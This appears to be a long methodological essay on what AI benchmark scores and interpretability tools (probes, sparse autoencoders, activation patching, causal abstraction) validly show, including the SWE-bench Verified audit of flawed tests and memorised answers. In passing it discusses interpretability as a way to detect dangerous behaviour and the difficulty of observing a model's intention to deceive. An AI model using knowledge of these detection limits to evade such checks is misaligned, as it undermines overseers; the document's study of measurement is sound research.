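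All of this is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results. The theorem is about agents that do well under every mixture of local interventions, whereas a model can do well in one unfamiliar group by relying on correlations that happen to hold there. Richens and Everitt themselves accept that a system may perform well without causal knowledge in many real settings.

Restricting a predictor to causes is also different from giving it a causal model. Someone who knows that A's schools give help to pupils who struggle will use help to make predictions in A, but will drop it in B on learning that parents there pay for it. The predictor that uses only reading at home ignores help in both districts. Nastl and Hardt's finding that effects of the outcome can improve predictions is therefore to be expected where those effects arise in much the same way in each group.

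### What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose an AI model solves 80 per cent of a benchmark's 500 programming tasks. People may want to conclude that it will do as well on similar tasks, that it has a certain ability, or that a new training method improved it. The table lists what each claim requires. The requirements for the first two are based on Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions.

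| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| It scored 80% here | The scoring followed the stated rule |
| It will do as well on similar tasks | The model has not learned from the test tasks, and the tasks are a large enough random sample of the kind in question. If "similar" includes other benchmarks, scores must also stay stable across them and be informative about other ways of scoring |
| It has this ability | The conditions for similar tasks hold. The tasks also capture the essentials of the ability and cover its range, and the scoring rewards success at it |
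| It improved because of this training method | The old and new models differ in nothing else that affects the score. If "improved" refers to the ability, the score must also reflect that ability |

Sample size is the easiest condition to check. With 500 independent tasks, the margin of error on a score of 80 per cent is about 3.5 points either way.

Generalising to other sets of tasks is harder. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of image classification, using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute error rates elsewhere but a much better guide to which model is best.

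A claim about ability also requires an argument about what the ability is. Under ImageNet's rule, an answer is correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. A model that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. Another model, shown a miniature schnauzer in a street, might guess two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and would get no marks even though all its guesses are sensible.

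These claims about similar tasks and ability don't explain why the model does well. A model that reached 80 per cent through better data could be as good at programming as one that reached it through a better algorithm. Only the claim about the training method is about what caused the gain, so only it needs internal validity.

Freiesleben and Zezulka have no separate category for such claims. They treat whether an algorithm yields models with lower expected error as part of generalising from the benchmark. Generalising in this way is enough to predict that models built in a certain way will do better, but not to credit the method. Suppose a company's old model scored 70 per cent and its new one, which had both a new training method and more data, scored 80. If the old model scores 78 when retrained by the old method with the extra data, the new method adds only 2 points on top of the data.

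The testing conditions can be a confounder too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about a widely used programming benchmark, reports that in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the test environments, the limits on how much text a model could process, and the software models use to work on the tasks. It then retested key models, and their performance improved significantly. Anyone who compared an old model's score from before the upgrade with a new model's score from after it might have credited the new model with gains that came from the upgrade.

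### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The same benchmark shows how a measurement failure can undermine every claim in the table except the report of the score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created in 2024. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems (27.6 per cent), which it chose because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

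That is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362. The share with flawed tests is probably lower among them, since a flawed test is one reason for a model to fail, but tests that are too easy to pass would be more likely to turn up there. Epoch AI previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the benchmark, and now labels it "Flawed".

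In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description at all. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

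OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

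Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, while remembered answers make it look better. A score of 80 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many similar bugs the model would fix in a project it had never seen. It is an equally poor guide to programming ability, because a model may fail because it did not guess the function name the tests expect, or pass because it remembers that name.

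The scores don't establish the claim about a training method either. Solving 31 of 500 tasks from memory would add 6.2 points to a score. The best reported score had risen by 6 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Exposure to the answers could alone produce a gain of that size, though it may not explain this one, since earlier models may have remembered answers too. If a new model was trained on more recent data as well as by a new method, the data might account for its entire gain.

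A company could remove this confounding by training two models on identical data and changing only the method. It could then say the method raised the score, but the method might have done so by making the model better at remembering answers, just as lessons that drilled question formats raised pass rates without improving reading.

Researchers also can't rely on the benchmark's rankings, although they could rely on ImageNet's. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. If one model's training data included more of the answers than another's, that model may rank higher even if it is worse at programming.

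## Do interpretability tools measure what they are said to measure?

Benchmarks record a model's answers. Interpretability researchers also want to know what goes on inside the model before it answers, partly because they hope to detect dangerous behaviour that tests of the answers would miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field, which relies on a few basic terms:

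- Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text or an image.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a verb, from a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list.
- Researchers call each pattern on the list a latent or a feature, and usually have a language model label it by summarising the texts that activate it most strongly.
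- A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out some task.
- In ablation, researchers remove part of the activations, for instance by setting it to zero, and see what changes.
- In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.
- In steering, they add a pattern to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction.

"Feature" can mean either an item on the autoencoder's list or something in the model that the item is supposed to reflect, much as "reading" might mean a test score or the ability behind it. Here, "latent" means the item on the list.

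A latent's activation is a measurement, and researchers may use the same measurement as evidence for very different claims. Suppose a latent in an image model tends to activate on photographs of birds with striped bellies.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The latent responds to striped bellies | It starts firing when someone stripes the belly and changes nothing else |
| The model learned in training to detect striped bellies | The latent passes that test, and no latent from an untrained model does |
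| Striped bellies are a basic unit of the model's own processing | Autoencoders of other sizes, or with other random starting points, find the same latent |
| The model uses this information when it answers | Changing the activations changes the answers as expected |

Only the last claim requires researchers to intervene inside the model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a method for reading a model's neurons, separates such claims by first naming the construct. It describes the set of neurons the method finds as "a measurement, not a claim that neurons are concepts".

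### What a probe's accuracy shows

Even if a probe correctly named the part of speech of 95 per cent of the words in new texts, the model might not have worked out the grammar. Most words have a usual part of speech, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how a probe could exploit this. The probe could learn to match the activations for "walk" with the label "verb", without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

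Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps throughout, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. The measure of interest is

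selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If one probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, its selectivity is 3 points. If another scores 94 and 70, its selectivity is 24, and its result is better evidence about grammar even though it is slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as multi-layer ones and were more selective. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas other researchers had compared probes to thermometers.

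*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether low selectivity is a fault in a method. Its own method prompts the model itself instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that standard it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that the activations contain no information about the random labels, which is doubtful because the activations at "walk" usually reveal that the word is "walk", and the word determines the label. Low selectivity may therefore mean that a method is good at identifying words. High selectivity is easier to interpret, because it means the probe does much better than it could by identifying words alone.

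Researchers now also design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control by a margin that position can't explain, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

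A probe can also detect a property that only correlates with the one researchers care about. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B 750 questions. A third came from a benchmark of deductive reasoning, a third from one classed as inductive and a third from one classed as abductive (choosing the best explanation). A probe on the 32nd of the model's 40 layers identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe trained to identify the benchmark necessarily scored 100 per cent too, because each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, which made the two sets of labels the same.

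Sahoo and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the questions.

That goes too far, because the experiment can't show that the model lacks a representation of deduction. Removing what the benchmark predicts makes the average activations for the three benchmarks nearly equal, and a linear probe of this kind can't distinguish groups whose averages are equal. The three types of reasoning have the same averages as the three benchmarks, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100 per cent accuracy was no evidence about reasoning. To test whether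 the model represents deduction, researchers would need deductive and abductive questions in the same format and style.

### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders don't need researchers to choose a property in advance. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a common hypothesis is that models store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, that is, its own pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates the activations **x** as

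**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

where each **d** is a direction and each *z* says how strongly that latent is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active latents. There may be tens of thousands of latents, far too many for people to label by hand. So one language model writes a label for each, and a language model then uses the label to predict where the latent fires. If the predictions are accurate, the label gets a high score.

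Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what these scores show by applying the procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained models, the same models before any training, and models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In one version of the randomized models, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment when it enters the model. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

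In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. A likely reason for the overlap is that even a random network processes a word in much the same way each time it appears. One latent from an untrained network fired on the word "papers" and was labeled as a latent for that word. The label correctly described what activated the latent, but the network hadn't learned anything about papers.

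A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned in training. Suppose 85 per cent of latents from a trained network and 80 per cent from a random network get a high score. A high score multiplies the odds that a latent came from the trained network by only 1.06 (0.85 / 0.80).

Another measure did distinguish the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity, which measures how widely it spreads over different words and word fragments. Entropy is 0 bits if the latent fires on a single word and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. High entropy isn't enough to distinguish a trained network, because the noise control had it too. But among the latents they examined in the largest model, only the trained network had ones that fired on many different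 words and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show whether autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used normally trained language models and randomised the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to those values. These baselines scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers picked the single latent that best predicted a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

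These baselines were less random than they sound. In the one that came closest to ordinary autoencoders in its labels and reconstruction, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A direction that moves this far can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, whereas two random directions in the main model, which has 2,304 activations per layer, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one autoencoder's reconstruction quality fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the directions could move within the limit.

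Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They invented 3,200 features, generated activations from them, and checked whether four types of autoencoder could recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

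### Are latents the model's own units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this would require a list of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction, which means it had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information it already had, and these could replace similar latents in the smaller autoencoder.

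One study tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had found. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Their example of coloured shapes shows why this happens. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Both describe every picture perfectly, but if training adds a penalty of 1 for each active latent, the penalty per picture is 2 for the small autoencoder and 1 for the large one. Training therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" whenever there are enough latents for the combinations. In the earlier example, learning only from texts could not distinguish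 novelty and topic from two mixtures of them. A preference for few active latents does settle which description is learned in such cases, but it can favour the mixtures.

The Einstein result doesn't prove that "scientist" is a more basic unit, since the second autoencoder has the same bias and someone had to choose its size too. But it undermines the idea that a latent must be basic because an autoencoder found it. It is also doubtful that autoencoders find a unique set of features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders with different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

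### Changing the input to test the measure

A latent can be a good detector without being a basic unit. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes how to score latents when researchers know which concepts are present. The scores measure how easily a concept can be recovered from the latents, whether it is split across several latents, and whether a single latent mixes several concepts. Even a latent with high scores may respond to something that usually accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself.

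A simple way to check a latent's label is to write new texts that fit it and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose existing label was "web development instructions", but which did not activate at all on texts written to fit that label. It responded instead to the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to promote the paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

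In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. These latents might be detecting words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the latents, depending on the combination.

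Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to show why an autoencoder might capture particular words better than the reasoning they appear in. Suppose "wait" always adds 1 unit in one direction. The rest of the reasoning, which people can phrase in many ways, has the same total energy (the sum of the squared amounts) but is spread over 100 directions, so each gets about 0.1 units. If the penalty for active latents removes anything below 0.2 and reduces everything else by 0.2, "wait" keeps 0.8 units, while the rest of the reasoning keeps, by their formula, at most about 5 per cent of its energy.

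If inserting "wait" into a text activates a latent, the word is enough to activate it, but reasoning without the word might activate it too. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model look for counterexamples among the latents that the insertions had not activated. The model produced non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No latent met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

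The criteria are strict, because a persistent adversary can probably find exceptions to any detector. A school district wouldn't abandon a reading test because one able pupil failed it. The results are strong evidence against calling these latents "reasoning features", but they don't show how often the latents would be wrong on ordinary text. The model might also represent reasoning through a combination of many latents.

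Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made the comparison more controlled by editing photographs. They first looked for latents that fire on photographs that people had labeled with a given attribute, such as a striped belly. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. One set might change a bird's belly from solid to striped but keep its pose and background, and the other removes an object, such as an umbrella, from a scene.

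Their score is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. Suppose the generator changes the bellies in 100 pictures from solid to striped. The latents for "striped" fire on 10 of the pictures before the edit and 70 after it, a change of +0.6. Those for "solid" fire on 80 before and 30 after, a change of −0.5. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, so the test passes the kind of check that label scores had failed.

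A better match with people's annotations didn't always come with a better response to edited photographs. For one type of autoencoder, adding latents improved the match with annotations of birds up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. This may be because a larger set contains more latents that match for the wrong reason. If most birds with striped bellies were photographed among reeds, a latent for reeds would match "striped belly" well, but it wouldn't respond if someone edited stripes onto the belly of a bird on a lawn. Klotz and colleagues recommend using a moderate number of latents.

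Editing the pictures validates a measure by intervening on its input, as announcing a speech did for the anxiety questionnaire, and provides the causal evidence that Borsboom's account of validity requires. It is again hard to identify what changed, because an image generator might blur the feathers while adding stripes, and the latent might respond to the blur. Klotz and colleagues checked the edited pictures by hand and with a classifier, and found that latents matched to other attributes stayed stable.

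They also had an advantage that many interpretability researchers lack, because anyone can see whether a belly is striped. If the construct is a state of the model, such as an intention to deceive, researchers can change the prompt but have no comparable way to see whether the intention changed.

### What a failed instrument is still good for

A latent that fails as a measure of reasoning may still be an excellent detector of the word "wait". Researchers can relabel the latent, as long as they drop the conclusions that depended on the old label.

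If researchers already know which concept they want, a probe is often the better tool. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on labelled images scored 0.998 out of 1 on data it had already seen, while the best combinations of latents from two types of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison favours the probe, which had more help from the labels, but it shows that the activations contained the information and the latents recovered only part of it.

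Autoencoders may be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes an argument by Peng and colleagues that autoencoders can do poorly on concepts chosen in advance and still excel at discovering unknown ones. For discovery, a latent only has to give researchers a hypothesis to test. Suppose they use an autoencoder to find 100 possible explanations for a model's odd behaviour, and 90 are wrong. If each takes an hour to test by changing the input, after 100 hours they will have ten promising explanations that they may never have thought of otherwise.

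A probe that detects the wrong thing can still be useful. One probe perfectly identified which of Sahoo and colleagues' three benchmarks a question came from. That result was not evidence about reasoning, but running the probe before the main experiment would have shown that the three sets of questions were too easy to tell apart.

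## Does intervening on a model's internals show what causes its behaviour?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that a probe or latent detects by changing the model's activations and checking whether its answers change. If they do, that is good evidence that the edit affected the answers, but much weaker evidence about which property the researchers edited.

### One patching experiment, step by step

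Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". They compared the two names' logits, the scores the model gives to possible next words. On average the right name scores about 3.5 higher, which makes it about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

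Earlier research suggested that the model works out whether the repeated name came first or second, and that its later layers then avoid the name in that position. One experiment checks whether this information is present after layer 8:

1. Run the model on the sentence above and store its activations after layer 8 at the last word. The repeated name, John, came second.
2. Run the model on the same sentence with the first two names swapped, so that John comes first. The right answer is still "Mary".
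3. Run the swapped sentence again, but replace its activations after layer 8 at the last word with the stored ones. The later layers should now avoid the second name, which is Mary, and choose "John".
4. Compare the logit difference in steps 2 and 3.

Over many such pairs of sentences, the patch reduced the logit difference by 123.6 per cent on average. A reduction of that size would change a logit difference of 3.5 to about −0.8, which makes the wrong name roughly twice as likely as the right one. The model gave the wrong name in 54.8 per cent of the patched runs.

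The experiment establishes that replacing these activations, on sentences like these, changed the logit difference by this much. Confounding is hardly a worry because the researchers decide which runs of GPT-2 get the patch, whereas keen head teachers could choose the reading programme for their schools. Researchers can also run the same sentence with and without the patch and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a pupil. This makes internal validity in Campbell's modest sense very easy to achieve.

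Identifying which property the patch changed is harder. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the names, which rules out most other properties. But suppose researchers patch activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the model outputs "Paris" as the Colosseum's location. They may have transferred the city, the country or the identity of the building.

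The model may also be able to reach the same answer in other ways. Some components are normally inactive but take over when researchers disturb another one, so if patching a component has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores it. Patching also combines activations from two runs, which may produce a state that no sentence would produce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that an experiment can show that an intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

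### A patch that works by an unused route

Replacing all the activations at some point in a model is a blunt intervention, so researchers often patch a single direction:

patched activations = original activations + (*p*ₛ − *p*ₒ) × **v**

Here **v** is a unit vector, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₒ are the components of the stored and original activations along it. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

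Their simplest example is a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output always equals the input. The first hidden number is "disconnected", because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

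Suppose the input is 1 and researchers patch in activations from a run with an input of 5.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third number patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the first and second together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, **v** points equally along the first two numbers, so the patch adds 2 to each, which brings their sum to 5, as in the other run. Changing the first number doesn't affect the output, but the second counts double, so adding 2 to it raises the output by 4. Judged by outputs alone, this patch is as good as the one on the third number, even though it sets the second number to 2, which never happens in an ordinary run.

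Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. They searched the hidden units of layer 8's MLP, a block within the layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output.

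| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference, MLP | Reduction in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three important later components don't read.)

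All three patches have large effects in the residual stream. In the MLP, however, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the model's prediction of the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

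They got similar results for facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. This may explain why other researchers had edited a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

Patching the MLP direction did reduce the model's preference for the right name, but that doesn't support the claim that this MLP normally passes the repeated name's position to later layers. Inferring this from the patch is like crediting tutoring software with gains that came from the adult beside the child.

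### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that such directions reflect how networks work and that a good method should find them.

Their main objection is to the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. They applied the test to the third hidden number in the small network, which is obviously the correct place to patch. Even this direction has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly labels a correct patch as an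 illusion.

The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, slightly better than for the correct one. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales what remains of the direction to length 1, which changes the numbers. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the correct direction look even worse, but in this network it gives 5 for both directions. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction here, with or without rescaling. However, a network with a single output is an extreme case, and this test isn't the only evidence for the contrast between the two places in GPT-2.

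Wu and colleagues also think the MLP result is too weak to need explaining. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they argue that the logit measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50 per cent, although the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the logits halfway matters, and three of them together would reliably change the answer.

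The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may not work for other pairs. In the experiments on names, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

In Wu and colleagues' own search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70 per cent of cases, while patching the MLP did so in about 4 per cent. The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 holds this information but disagree about how to describe a patch that works somewhere else.

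Part of that disagreement is about the choice of units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network's hidden activations can be described in rotated coordinates, where the "misleading" direction is the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components. Whether the patch is misleading also depends on its purpose. It may be a good way to change an answer, but it matters to someone who wants to know what normally produces the answer that patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

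### Can any model be matched to any algorithm?

Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a model carries out a particular algorithm. To test this using causal abstraction, they choose a map between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the model, and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer. The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

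Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network to any algorithm for the task. The network must solve the task and have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. No layer may lose information about the input, and in every layer some activation must lead to each possible output.

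Suppose, for example, that a layer's activation is 0.3, 1.1, 1.9 or 2.4, depending on which of four sentences the model reads, and that the algorithm has a variable that is "yes" for the first and last sentences. A flexible map can list 0.3 and 2.4 as "yes" and the others as "no". If the researchers then change "yes" to "no", the map only needs to turn "no" into an activation that makes the model give the answer the algorithm now gives, and the assumptions guarantee that there is one. The map's success comes from the list and the chosen activation, so it doesn't show that the model contains anything like the variable.

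Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real networks. On the task with Mary and John, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy with language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new examples, so the maps had not just memorised their training data.

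In practice, though, Sutter and colleagues' maps couldn't match every algorithm. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of inputs, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. They suspect their maps weren't powerful enough. They also compare the perfect map in their proof to extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

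As with autoencoders, researchers can check the method by applying it to an untrained network. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This is evidence about what the model has learned, whereas a flexible map that already succeeds on the untrained network provides none.

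A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. This is only modest support for the assumption, because researchers who search with linear maps would probably miss such a case.

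*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can go wrong too, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

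### Detecting a concept and changing it alone

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether steering with a latent that responds to only one concept changes only that concept. It used two small language models and artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the usual correlational measures, most latents were sensitive to a single concept, although each concept was spread over several latents.

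The researchers then took the latent that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and measured the effect on all four concepts. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = size of the effect on the intended concept / total size of the effects on the other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. This total covers every value of the other concepts, such as each subject area, so many small side effects can produce a low score. Some latents scored much higher than average.

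The side effects came from the individual latents, not from interactions between them. Suppose steering with a "past tense" latent raises the score for positive sentiment by 1, and steering with a "positive sentiment" latent raises it by 3. If the two don't interact, steering with both should raise it by 4. Adding the separate effects in this way predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two latents can therefore work without interfering with each other even though each also changes concepts other than its own.

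This is good evidence that correlational measures don't predict selective control. It is weaker evidence about how often steering has side effects in larger models or on natural text. The researchers measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer rather than from the text it wrote. They checked those probes on ordinary activations, but steering at five times the normal maximum may produce activations on which the probes make different errors. Some of the side effects could be measurement errors caused by the treatment, as when lessons that drilled question formats raised pass rates.

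### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims about a model's internals should list the assumptions behind them, as economists are expected to do. For patching, these include that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. They point out that a large patching effect can't confirm that no dormant route was activated, because a dormant route can produce a large effect too.

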